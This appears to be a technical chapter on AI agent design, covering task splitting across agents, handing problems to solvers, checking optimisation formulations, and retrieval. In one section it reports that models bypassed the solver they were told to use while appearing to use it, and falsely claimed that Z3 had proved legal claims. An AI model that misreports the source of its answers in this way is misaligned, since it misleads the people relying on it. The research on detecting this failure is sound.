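| 3 | 3.4 | 91% | 3.1 |

Two tiers work best here. The best number of tiers rises very slowly with the number of findings, to three for 10,000 and four for a million.

But this benefit depends on the generous assumption that a summary of ten findings has the same 2% chance of being wrong as a single finding. If every error in a sub-agent's findings got into its summary, the main context would be error-free only 13% of the time, however many tiers there were. So sub-agents protect the main agent only to the extent that they keep errors out of their summaries. Rong He also concedes that treating one wrong item as total failure is too harsh, since a long report can often still be useful with a wrong fact in it.

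Splitting the work can also reduce cost, because a single agent re-reads its growing context at every step, so its cost grows faster than its number of findings. Rong He calculates that, on the same budget, two tiers can do enough extra searching to overtake a single agent at about 403 findings. Most of the 7,244 real coding sessions examined were much smaller. The median agent received 22 or 40 tool results, depending on the product, and only 7.8% of sessions used a sub-agent.

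### Single agents against teams

Few comparisons between single agents and teams are fair, because the teams often get different prompts or a larger computing budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, holding the tools, prompts and total computing budget constant across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The teams differed in whether a coordinator directed the work and whether the members could talk to each other. The nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

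The table shows average success rates across models, and the change relative to a single agent for the best and worst kind of team on each task:

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
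| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

How easily each task could be divided explains the extremes. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None of them needed the others' results until the end. Crafting an object took a single agent about three turns, because it only had to look up the recipe, move the materials and craft. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, and used up its budget on messages about a job that one agent could do alone.

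The differences in the middle of the table are too small to mean much, especially since the software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per combination. Across all results, teams lowered performance by an average of 0.3%.

Kim and colleagues also propose a threshold, where adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is plausible because a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination still adds overhead. But on the office tasks, a single agent scored well above the threshold and the best team still did slightly better. The statistical model behind the threshold explained only 37% of the variation in held-out results, although it predicted the best structure correctly 87% of the time. How the task divides is a better guide than the 45% figure.

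The paper reports error amplification factors of 17.2 for teams whose members work separately and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator that checks their work. These factors estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, but the teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

### When splitting wins

Splitting a task into steps has both hurt and helped the same small model, gpt-oss-20b. In Bu and colleagues' test, it solved 81.5% of short maths problems in one call and 55.5% through the pipeline. But on a long bookkeeping task in Anchan and Sen's *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), it did better when the task was split.

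The task was to keep a running balance through a ledger of transactions. Some transactions reversed or released an earlier one and identified it only by its number, so the amount had to come from memory. A single agent worked through the whole ledger in one conversation. In the split version, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a note for the next, containing the balance, any open holds and the last twelve transactions. Out of 100 ledgers of each length, the final balance was correct in:

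| Transactions | Single agent | Split every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 64 |
| 50 | 4 | 18 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 |

The single agent made more errors as its context filled up, getting 2.7% of steps wrong with under 2,000 tokens and 71% wrong with more than 36,000. Splitting the task avoids that decline but adds a loss at every handover, so it works better only when the handover losses are smaller than the decline it avoids.

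Anchan and Sen turn this into a formula. Suppose each step adds k tokens to the single agent's context, each token in the context adds λ to the chance of a failed step, and each handover has a chance h of ruining the run. Fresh agents start from notes of s tokens. (The paper works with logarithms of success probabilities, which are nearly the same as failure probabilities when failures are rare.) If agents hand over after every step, splitting wins once the number of steps exceeds:

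2(h + λs) / (λk)

In the paper's illustration, k is 400, s is 300, h is 2% and λ is five in a million. With these values, splitting is the better choice from 22 steps onwards. Fewer handovers would be better still, since the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2h/(λk)), or four to five here. For a model that copes twice as well with long contexts, λ would be half as large and the threshold would rise from 22 steps to 42. If accuracy didn't fall with context length, splitting would never help in this way. As long-context performance improves, a single agent should therefore remain the better choice for longer tasks.

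The researchers measured the model's decline and the handover loss separately, and used these measurements to predict that splitting would win on ledgers of about 10 transactions or more. Splitting won at all three lengths they tested, but none was shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted crossing point is unconfirmed.

The ledger also made good notes unusually easy to write. Every reversal or release referred to something at most twelve steps back, so a note listing the last twelve transactions gave the next agent everything it could need. MAKER, the system that solved the million-move puzzle, passed on the complete position at every step and so lost almost nothing. The formula's h would be much higher for an agent that has to explain a software bug it only partly understands.

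A good split also has to follow the structure of the task, and the model has to be able to do the smaller pieces. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which a model had to process many investors' transactions using long price tables. When an expert divided the work by investor, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. Frameworks that divided the work themselves gained at most 6.6 points. Even with the expert's division, GPT-4o's score rose only from 22.1 to 22.6, probably because it couldn't do the individual pieces reliably.

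For the airline, these results favour keeping a single cancellation request with one agent, because the conversation is short and the decision may depend on a detail the customer mentioned at the start. A backlog of 500 unrelated refund requests is much better suited to splitting, if each agent gets the customer's original message and the full policy instead of a summary.

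## Handing the problem to a deterministic solver

No matter how an agent splits a task, a language model still does each piece, and ordinary software would do some of the pieces better. A deterministic solver follows fixed rules, so it can guarantee its answer to the problem as stated. A calculator that adds up a customer's fares is a simple solver. More powerful solvers assign crews to flights or plan delivery routes, which involve far too many combinations to try one by one.

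The agent then writes the formulation, which states the problem for the solver as variables (the decisions to make), constraints (the rules) and an objective (the quantity to minimise or maximise). The solver's guarantee covers only this formulation, so if the agent leaves out a rule, the solver finds the best answer to a different problem.

### An optimal rota that breaks the law

Suppose an airport help desk needs one person on each of four shifts, early and late on Monday and Tuesday. The early shift runs from 6am to 2pm and the late shift from 2pm to 10pm. Ana costs $100 a shift, Ben $120 and Cara $150. Nobody may work twice in a day, Ben is free only on Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning, and the law requires 11 hours of rest between shifts.

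The formulation needs 12 variables, one for each person and shift, which equal 1 if the person works that shift and 0 if not. For every shift, the three variables must add up to 1. For every person and day, the two variables can add up to at most 1. Ben's variables are 0 for the two shifts he can't work. The objective is to minimise total wages. The rest rule adds one more constraint per person:

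x(Monday late) + x(Tuesday early) ≤ 1

Here is what a solver would return if the agent forgot that last constraint, and one of the cheapest rotas if the agent remembered it:

| Shift | Rest rule missing | Rest rule included |
|---|---|---|
| Monday early | Ana | Ana |
| Monday late | Ben | Cara |
| Tuesday early | Ben | Ben |
| Tuesday late | Ana | Ana |
| Total cost | $440 | $470 |

The solver correctly labels both rotas "optimal", since no cheaper rota satisfies the constraints it received each time. But the first rota is illegal: Ben finishes at 10pm and starts again at 6am. A manager who saw only the totals would prefer it. A forgotten rule often looks like a saving, because removing a constraint can never raise the lowest achievable cost.

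### Three ways to write the solver

In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how often models get the formulation right. Their benchmark, CP-SynC-XL, has 100 problems, such as scheduling bus drivers and choosing warehouse locations. Each problem comes with many sets of input data, for a total of 4,577 instances. The researchers tested GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, which they describe as frontier models from late 2025.

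Each model wrote a program for every problem in three ways. In plain Python, the model had to design the search itself. With OR-Tools, an open-source library, it wrote the formulation in Python and left the search to the library's solver. With MiniZinc, it wrote the formulation in a language designed for stating constraints, and the same solver did the search. A checker then tested every answer against the true constraints and, where the problem had an objective, against the true optimum.

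These are the results for GPT-5.3-Codex, with a limit of 256 seconds per instance:

| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 63.4% | 14.7% | 21.9% | 81.2% |
| OR-Tools | 70.2% | 8.4% | 21.4% | 89.3% |
| MiniZinc | 52.2% | 4.3% | 43.5% | 92.4% |

For all three models, OR-Tools gave the most correct answers and MiniZinc's answers were the most trustworthy. A plain Python program can output anything, including a decent but suboptimal answer. An answer from OR-Tools must at least satisfy every constraint the model wrote down. MiniZinc also rejects badly formed input before the search starts, which exposes some errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. However, MiniZinc returned far fewer answers. The solver was the same, so the researchers think the models were worse at writing MiniZinc.

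A solver therefore removes search errors but not errors in translating the problem for the solver. The researchers counted 837 cases in which an OR-Tools program returned an answer that the correct formulation rules out, and inspected 750 of them by hand. All 750 came from misreading the problem description. In 38% of them, the model had silently dropped one or two constraints from a long description, like the missing rest rule. In another 16%, it had recognised a well-known problem and written the textbook formulation instead of the one described. A further 10% came from misreading special values, such as a zero used as a marker.

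The remaining 36% came from confusion over how the program should report its decisions. The researchers blame an ambiguity between the model and the checker, so some of these answers might have been usable.

### Asking the model to speed up the search

Difficult problems can take a solver a long time. Wang, Song and colleagues tried to get faster programs from the model with a second prompt that suggested standard techniques, such as tighter bounds on the variables. The median speed-up was at most 12%, and with plain Python and OR-Tools, between 40 and 63% of the instances solved under both prompts took longer with the second.

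The effect on accuracy depended on the model. For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, no measure moved by more than 3.6 points. For DeepSeek-V3.2 with OR-Tools, the share of instances solved correctly fell from 43.9% to 36.5%, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 83.9% to 67.8%.

A bound speeds up the search by excluding possibilities, which is safe only if none of them could have been the best answer. The bounds that GPT-5.3-Codex added were usually mathematically valid, while DeepSeek-V3.2's were more often unjustified guesses. The worst shortcut was to guess the optimum and have the solver look only for a solution that matched it. In the rota example, a model might guess $440 because Ana and Ben are the two cheapest people, then require a rota that costs exactly that. The rest rule makes such a rota impossible, so the solver would correctly report that the problem has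 no solution. Only two of GPT-5.3-Codex's programs used this shortcut, but their accuracy fell by an average of 33 points.

The researchers conclude that the model should write the variables, constraints and objective, and leave the search to the solver. This seems right for weaker models. For the two stronger ones, the better reason to leave the search to the solver is that the extra effort gained almost nothing.

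### Answers that did not come from the solver

An agent can also skip the solver while appearing to use it. In work by Wang, Song and colleagues, models wrapped the call to OR-Tools in code that switched to a home-made Python search when an instance was hard. They also added time limits that would have stopped the search early. The researchers had to forbid both in their prompts. In both cases the program still returns an answer, but the solver's guarantee no longer applies to it.

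*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) found a more blatant version in legal reasoning. The researchers gave five models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a claim about the contract, and asked whether the clause guarantees the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each model translated the clause and the claim into formal logic. Its prompt then told it to reach a verdict by running Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The researchers ran Z3 themselves on the same translations and compared the results with the models' verdicts.

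All five models sometimes reported that the logic settled a claim when Z3 had left it open. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid inputs lowered Qwen's rate to 28.6%. The researchers infer from these mismatches that the models had reasoned informally and presented the result as the solver's output.

The models' own verdicts were more accurate than Z3's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the human labels 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for Z3 working from Claude's translations, and the other four models showed the same pattern. Z3 leaves a claim undecided whenever the translation lacks a necessary assumption, while a model fills the gap with a guess that is often right. But a lawyer who believes a solver has proved a claim will check it less carefully than an opinion.

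This failure is easy to prevent in an agent because the harness runs every tool call and can keep a log. The harness can copy the solver's output directly into the answer and label a result "proved" only if the log contains a matching solver run.

### Agents on commissioned projects

Benchmark problems usually come with a complete description, but real clients leave out information. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents under those conditions, using 31 tasks from paid projects in operations research, the field that applies mathematical optimisation to business decisions. The projects covered ten industries and were worth $3.68 million in total. The agents received the client's original files with identifying details removed, and could question a simulated client at any time. A hidden checker then tested whether the agents' decisions obeyed all of the client's hard constraints,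 and an attempt passed only if every test case passed.

Each of the 11 models attempted every task five times. Grok 4.6 did best, passing on 88.39% of its attempts, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.52%. Claude Opus 5 passed on 77.42%, and Hy3 had the lowest rate at 45.16%. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra.

Among the attempts that passed, each model's results averaged 97 to 101% of the quality of the expert solution that the client had accepted. So these agents could usually optimise well, and their main difficulty was producing a plan that obeyed every rule. Failed attempts account for about 86% of the gap between Grok 4.6's overall score and the expert's.

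The researchers also classified the errors in the agents' work. Coding and delivery mistakes were the largest category for only two of the 11 models. For Claude Opus 5, 42.7% of the errors concerned fixed constraints like those in the rota. For Grok 4.6, 69.0% concerned the objective or the treatment of uncertainty. These are shares of all errors, including harmless ones, so they don't measure how often each type made an attempt fail.

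The agents could have avoided some of these mistakes by asking more questions later. They asked between 86.7% and 98.3% of their questions before writing any solver code. At that stage, at most 37% of any model's questions led to a confirmed fix. The figure was about 71% for questions that Hy4 preview asked once it had a complete solution that had not yet passed its own checks. Late questions were rare and probably concerned a specific problem, which makes them more likely to lead to a fix but is also a good reason to ask them. An agent might not think to ask about rest periods at the start, but it could after seeing Ben's name on two consecutive shifts.

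### Why a clean run gives nothing to repair from

Developers commonly let an agent repair its own formulation by sending back the solver's messages. This works well when the solver reports a failure. If the agent wrongly recorded that neither Ana nor Cara can work late on Tuesday, no rota would exist, because Ben can't take that shift either. The solver can then identify a minimal set of conflicting constraints, which would include both wrong entries. An offline solver also produces an error that the agent can act on.

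Without the rest rule, the solver returns "optimal, $440". Nothing in that output shows that a rule is missing, and the agent has no correct total to compare it with. If the agent tries again, it has no new information.

*ReLoop* (Lian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows how often code that runs can give the wrong result. It introduces 190 inventory problems for retailers, in which constraints such as shelf life, storage space and delivery times affect each other. Code from DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a feasible solution, meaning one that satisfied the constraints in the code, for 91.1% of the problems, but the correct result for only 0.5%.

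A more structured prompt raised the correct share to 3.7% but broke much of the code, so only 53.2% of the problems got a feasible solution. Sending the solver's error messages back to the model raised the feasible share to 97.4%, but the correct share only to 5.8%. Most of the failures that had produced an error now produced a feasible but wrong solution, with no error to reveal it. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), reports that error messages address only the 21 to 31% of failures that are pure coding errors.

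A loop like this may even introduce omissions, since the agent can resolve a conflict by deleting a constraint. If the rest rule were part of the conflict, the agent could delete the rule to get a run without errors.

### Changing a number to see whether the answer moves

ReLoop, a system by Lian and colleagues, tests for missing constraints by making an extreme change to a constraint's number. This should change the answer if the constraint is in the formulation, so if the answer stays the same, the constraint is probably missing.

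A language model first lists the constraints and the cost or revenue terms that the problem description calls for. ReLoop then changes the number each one depends on, for example by multiplying a capacity by 0.001 or a demand by 100, and solves the problem again. If the objective changes by less than 5%, ReLoop triggers a repair. It records changes between 5 and 30% but doesn't act on them. If the change is above 30%, or the problem no longer has a solution, it treats the constraint as present.

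For the rota, the test could raise the minimum rest from 11 hours to 1,100. In the correct formulation, each person could then work only one shift. Three people can't cover four shifts that way, so no solution exists and the constraint passes the test. In the faulty formulation, the cost stays at $440, which reveals the omission.

ReLoop also uses a structured prompt that takes the model through four stages: understanding the problem, writing the mathematics, writing the code and checking it. With everything switched on, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on the retail problems rose from 22.6% to 31.1%. Lian and colleagues' own breakdown shows that all of this gain came from the structured prompt, although Peran and colleagues credit the perturbation test. The test did help on a set of simpler problems, where it corrected 11 answers and spoiled two, raising the same model's accuracy from 75.4% to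 79.8%.

The difference lies in the type of mistake. On the simpler problems, the models tended to make isolated omissions, which the test can find. On the retail problems, they often misunderstood the whole structure. The test can miss this because the result of a formulation that is wrong throughout can still change when its numbers do.

An incorrect number can also get past the test. If the agent wrote 8 hours of rest where the law requires 11, the formulation would allow Ben's illegal shifts, but the test would still show that the rest constraint has an effect. If the model overlooked a rule while reading the description, it may also leave that rule off its list of things to test. Because the same model writes the formulation and the list, their errors are correlated, meaning they tend to fall on the same cases.

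ReLoop's safeguard against bad repairs can also undo correct ones. It reverses any repair that changes the objective by more than 4%, since a large change might mean that the repair has damaged something. But correcting the rota raises the cost from $440 to $470, a change of 6.8%. Under the rule as the paper states it, ReLoop would detect the missing rest rule, accept the model's fix, and then restore the illegal version.

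### Tests without false alarms

The perturbation test can also flag a correct formulation. Suppose Ben could work any shift. The cheapest legal rota would then give Ana both early shifts, Ben both late ones, and Cara none. If the formulation limits Cara's hours, cutting that limit to almost zero wouldn't change the cost, so the test would wrongly report the constraint as missing.

Li and Hai (2026) prove in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* that no threshold solves this problem. The test will fail some correct formulations at any threshold above zero, and at zero it never flags anything. They replace the threshold with relations that every correct formulation must obey. For instance, a larger budget can't make the best result worse, and a plan with no requirements to meet should have zero cost. A violation proves that the formulation doesn't match the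 stated roles of the numbers.

They planted errors in formulations built from 326 correct ones and compared their tests with their own version of ReLoop's detector, without its repair loop. Their tests ran once with a correct reference formulation to consult and once without, as in real use. The table shows the share of formulations that each method flagged:

| Formulation | New tests, with reference | New tests, without reference | Perturbation test |
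|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint omitted | 42.9% | 0% | 86.8% |
| Constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% | 63.6% |
| Cost or revenue term omitted | 44.2% | 19.9% | 89.8% |
| Minimises instead of maximising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% | 56.4% |
| One number ten times too large | 38.8% | 38.5% | 78.4% |
| No error | 0% | 0% | 54.9% |

The perturbation test catches more errors, but it also flags more than half of the correct formulations. The new tests raise no false alarms here, but in real use they miss every omitted constraint, the error that Wang, Song and colleagues found most often. Without a reference, their expected results come from the formulation being tested, so a rota with no rest rule passes because it is consistent with itself.

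Li and Hai also prove which errors their tests can't detect. The tests miss an extra constraint if it never affects a test run. They also miss a doubling of the whole objective, but this error is harmless because the best plan stays the same. If a single number is wrong by a constant factor, changing only that number won't reveal the mistake, because the answer still moves in the right direction.

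Swapping two interchangeable items can expose an error in the formulation. Ana and Cara have the same availability, so exchanging their wages should not change the cheapest total. If the formulation always multiplies Ana's wage by ten, the cheapest legal rota costs $1,420 before the swap and $1,820 after.

The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that someone has correctly identified what each number in the problem means. When Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model, did this, the strict version of the tests flagged 155 of 562 formulations that had given the right answer. About three quarters of these flags came from the model's misreadings, such as mistaking an hourly rate for a capacity. A more cautious version reduced the false alarms to 13, but it caught only 15.9% of the wrong formulations, compared with 27.6% for the strict version.

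Some of the flags were correct, because a wrong formulation can produce the right total. Among the planted errors the tests are meant to detect, 23.8% left the optimal value unchanged. In the version of the rota where Ben can work any shift, the cheapest total is $440 with or without the rest rule. Without the rule, the solver might return either a legal or an illegal rota at that price.

### Comparing the mathematics with the code

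Models often write a formulation in mathematical notation before turning it into code, so a verifier can compare the two versions. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) translates both into a common form and uses a solver to look for a plan that one version permits and the other forbids. If no such plan exists and both versions rank the plans in the same order, the two agree.

The test covered 3,034 problems and six sizes of Qwen2.5, a model family from 2024. In 1,905 cases the mathematics and the code provably disagreed, and ReLoop flagged only 181 of the 1,897 for which it gave a verdict. In one case, the mathematics required at least as many toy planes as toy boats, while the code required at least as many boats as planes. ReLoop marked the program as verified because both versions gave the correct maximum of 623, since the best plan contained neither toy.

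These figures don't mean that ReLoop approved more than 1,700 wrong answers, because a disagreement shows only that at least one version is wrong. If the error is in the mathematics, the answer can still be right. Zhang and colleagues also label their ReLoop result "execution", so it may mostly reflect the check that the code runs. The low false-alarm rate suggests the same. ReLoop flagged only 0.4% of the pairs that agreed, whereas Li and Hai's version of the perturbation test flagged 54.9% of correct formulations.

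Agreement between the two versions is weak evidence that either matches the user's request. One problem asked for the cheapest mix of tour packages that met two quality requirements. The smallest model left both requirements out of the mathematics and the code, so the solver returned an optimal plan to buy nothing at a cost of zero, when the correct plan cost 16,300.

ORSMT's repairs raised the share of outputs with matching mathematics and code from 43.2% to 88.2%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 27.1% to 40.2%. When Zhang and colleagues added ORSMT to OptiMind, a stronger existing system, it produced 683 more matches but only 19 more correct answers.

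A verifier has to check the original problem description to find omissions that both versions share. Zhang and colleagues had a model compare each line of a formulation with that description. The model flagged 410 of 576 wrong answers but also 373 of 876 correct ones, so nearly half of its warnings were false alarms.

For a recurring task, checking the answer may be easier than checking the formulation. CP-SynC-XL and OR-License both scored answers with a checker that held the full rules. The help desk could likewise use a short program that flags rest gaps of less than 11 hours in any rota. It would catch Ben's illegal shifts whether the agent had forgotten the rest rule, mistyped it or bypassed the solver. It would not catch a legal rota that costs too much, and someone must first write the rule correctly. A check on an agent's actions just before they run works the same way and also depends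 on a correctly written rule.

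## Giving the agent documents to work from

An agent can't follow a rule that appears in neither its training data nor its input. A language model learns from text that existed before its training ended, and that text may leave out an airline's refund policy or include only last year's version. Retrieval means finding documents or records and placing them in the model's input before it answers or acts. When the model uses them to write an answer, the process is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

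### From a question to a passage

To index documents for retrieval, software splits them into passages and converts each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning. The agent then writes a query, which the software converts in the same way.

To rank the passages, the software compares each passage vector d with the query vector q, usually by cosine similarity:

(q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

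The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The harness inserts the k best-scoring passages into the model's input, and the model bases its answer or its next tool call on them. An agent can also use what it has read to write a better query and search again.

The score measures only resemblance. A passage can match a question closely and still be out of date or apply to another country.

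### Documents, live records and memory

An agent may also look up a live record in a database, such as a reservation by its number. The database returns the record's current contents or an error, whereas a search for the closest passages nearly always returns something, even if nothing in the index contains the answer.

A third source is the agent's own memory, the notes it saved during earlier work. The software can search these notes like documents, but nobody edits them when the facts change. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes how a note can still link correctly to the record it came from after a newer one has replaced that record, so checking the link would not reveal that the note is out of date.

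*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memories containing several versions of the same fact, such as which team a player belongs to. Every version matches the player's name, so similarity does not identify the current one. One memory followed a policy about what to retain, and another kept everything. Both ranked the same statement first for every test query. Yet when the statements had no dates, accuracy differed between the two memories by 29.5 points for one model and 65.6 for another. The difference must therefore have come from the other statements in the input.

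### How much documents help

Retrieval is meant to prevent errors caused by gaps or outdated information in a model's training knowledge, and it can do this well. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as agents on 413 questions written by practising US lawyers. The agents could search the web and case law, open documents and search what they had saved. An answer passed only if it met every item on the lawyers' checklist and its cited sources were valid.

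Claude Opus 4.8 did best, passing 42.9% of the questions with tools and 8.7% without them. The average gain across the models was 22.5 points. Some of that gain may come from the extra steps, because the models without tools had to answer in a single call.

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, tested seven Gemini models on invented patients. They chose some cases because the medical guidance had recently changed, and others because US and international guidance differed. The table shows how often the models' plans followed the right guidance, calculated from the averages and gains in the paper:

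| Cases | No documents | Web search | Correct guideline supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently revised guidance | 70.9% | 75.5% | 85.9% |
| International guidance | 58.1% | 62.3% | 77.0% |
| The same cases under US guidance | 69.2% | 68.8% | 82.4% |

Web search helped where the models' own knowledge was weak and made almost no difference on the US cases. The last column is more worrying, because the models had the guidelines that the researchers used to build the cases and the grading criteria, and still missed 14 to 23% of the cases.

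### What went wrong in legal research tools

In the best-known test of commercial retrieval products, *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal queries to three research tools. Some of the vendors had advertised their products as free of hallucinations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it made a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. More than one in six answers from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI met this definition, as did a third of those from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research.

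All three did better than GPT-4 without retrieval, but Ask Practical Law AI did so partly by giving an incomplete answer or no answer to 62% of the queries. Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately. The queries were deliberately difficult and the products have changed since, so the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

The causes are more lasting. The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, which let the researchers infer what contributed to each hallucination. The categories overlap:

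| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI far more than Westlaw, which often had good documents and misread them.

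### The right passage is not found

In one query, Magesh and colleagues asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved articles about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. To find relevant articles, the tool would have had to identify the real issue, negligence, before searching.

Medicine has the same problem. Bergamaschi and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash choose up to five guidelines by title from a catalogue of 354. It picked the right one for 97.3% of treatment cases, where the condition is usually known, but for only 56.1% of diagnosis cases, where the agent doesn't yet know which condition to look for in the titles.

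Poor retrieval can also make answers worse. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had 18 medical experts check every stage of retrieval for 200 questions. Only 22% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and together they covered a third of the facts a good answer needed. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024, gave less factual and less complete answers with these passages than without any. Filtering out irrelevant passages and rewriting the query raised Llama's score by 12% on one medical exam and GPT-4o's by 3.4%.

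Newer models seem to handle imperfect results better. On Bergamaschi and colleagues' main set of 3,200 cases, web search raised the average score slightly, by 0.8 points, rather than lowering it.

### The passage is found but ignored

Magesh and colleagues asked the tool Ask Practical Law AI when courts apply the "undue burden" test to abortion laws. It answered as if the test were still in force, though the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles the tool cited discussed the change, and one had the overturning of Roe v. Wade in its title.

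Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, isolated this failure by giving models the evidence directly, so they didn't have to search for it. For each of 1,709 revisions, they gave 14 models the old medical recommendation and evidence from the guideline that revised it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases but included the whole change in its new recommendation in only 77.9%. Typical errors were leaving out a condition or applying the advice to the wrong group of patients.

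An incomplete answer isn't always harmful, and 91.6% of the same model's recommendations were clinically correct. But in a separate sample of 300 answers, two clinicians found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those medically wrong.

### Outdated, conflicting and misplaced sources

Lexis+ AI described a California rule on searching cars as good law and supported this by citing *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned the rule. An old document can be worse than none, because models tend to follow the text in their input. When Bergamaschi and colleagues supplied the superseded edition of a guideline, every model scored lower than it had without a document.

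If sources conflict, the agent has to decide which one governs. Lexis+ AI wrongly answered that one federal circuit had not settled which causation test applies when employees claim retaliation over family or medical leave. It treated older lower-court rulings as conflicting with the circuit's most recent controlling decision, which they can't override. In the tests by Drozdov and colleagues, the 13 models passed on 20.4% of questions that required reconciling several authorities and 29.9% of the others. Every model had this gap, and longer checklists didn't explain it.

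A source may also be correct but meant for a different region. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that models treating a British patient sometimes used local terms, such as a 999 ambulance transfer, while applying US treatment criteria. Giving the models the wrong region's guideline sharply lowered their scores. In *Promise or Precaution*, a small study of a deployed medical search tool, clinicians in six countries rated the tool's results. Results from US searches matched management guidelines better than those from searches elsewhere.

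Retrieval can also return a record for the wrong person. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff's surname was Luther. Similarly, a customer service agent could open the booking of another passenger with the same name. Searching by reservation number avoids most of these mistakes.

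### Related text that doesn't answer the question

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines retrieved text as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question and, when it supports several, contains enough information to choose between them. The paper gives the example of a question about which country Ali lives in, where the only passage found says that Ali lives in Paris. Most people would answer France, but there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille would make France the clear answer.

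The researchers found that models abstained less often once they had text to work from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. This is partly what retrieval is for, since many of the questions had become answerable. The better evidence comes from 115 difficult questions that people had sorted by whether the text was sufficient:

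| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |

Claude was the most reliable of the three models when it had sufficient text, but it gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time when it didn't. These are 2024 models and only 52 of the questions had insufficient text, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

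### Agents that search repeatedly

An agent that can search again may correct a bad first query and, in principle, check whether a later case has overturned the one it found. All the agents in *Legal Research Bench* could do this, but even the best failed more than half of the questions. The models tested were released between February and June 2026, so they did not include GPT-6 Astra.

The models that searched most were not the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 29 tool calls per question, while Kimi K2.6 made 112 and passed only 15.5% of the questions. GPT-5.5 cost more than twice as much per question as Opus and scored slightly lower. A weak model may search more because it is struggling, so these results don't show that extra searching is useless for a given model. Drozdov and colleagues looked at the order of the tool calls and found that stronger agents used more of them to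 read and verify sources instead of searching again.

The agents usually got most of an answer right. Opus earned 85.4% of the available marks but often missed at least one required element, which for a lawyer could be the exception that decides the case.

### Why a citation is not proof

A citation doesn't guarantee that the source exists, supports the claim, or is still valid. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Checking that the link works would not catch this error.

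Westlaw's tool sometimes did the reverse, stating a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software hid citations to cases flagged as bad law but left the claims in place. If so, a safeguard against bad citations removed the evidence a reader needed to spot the error.

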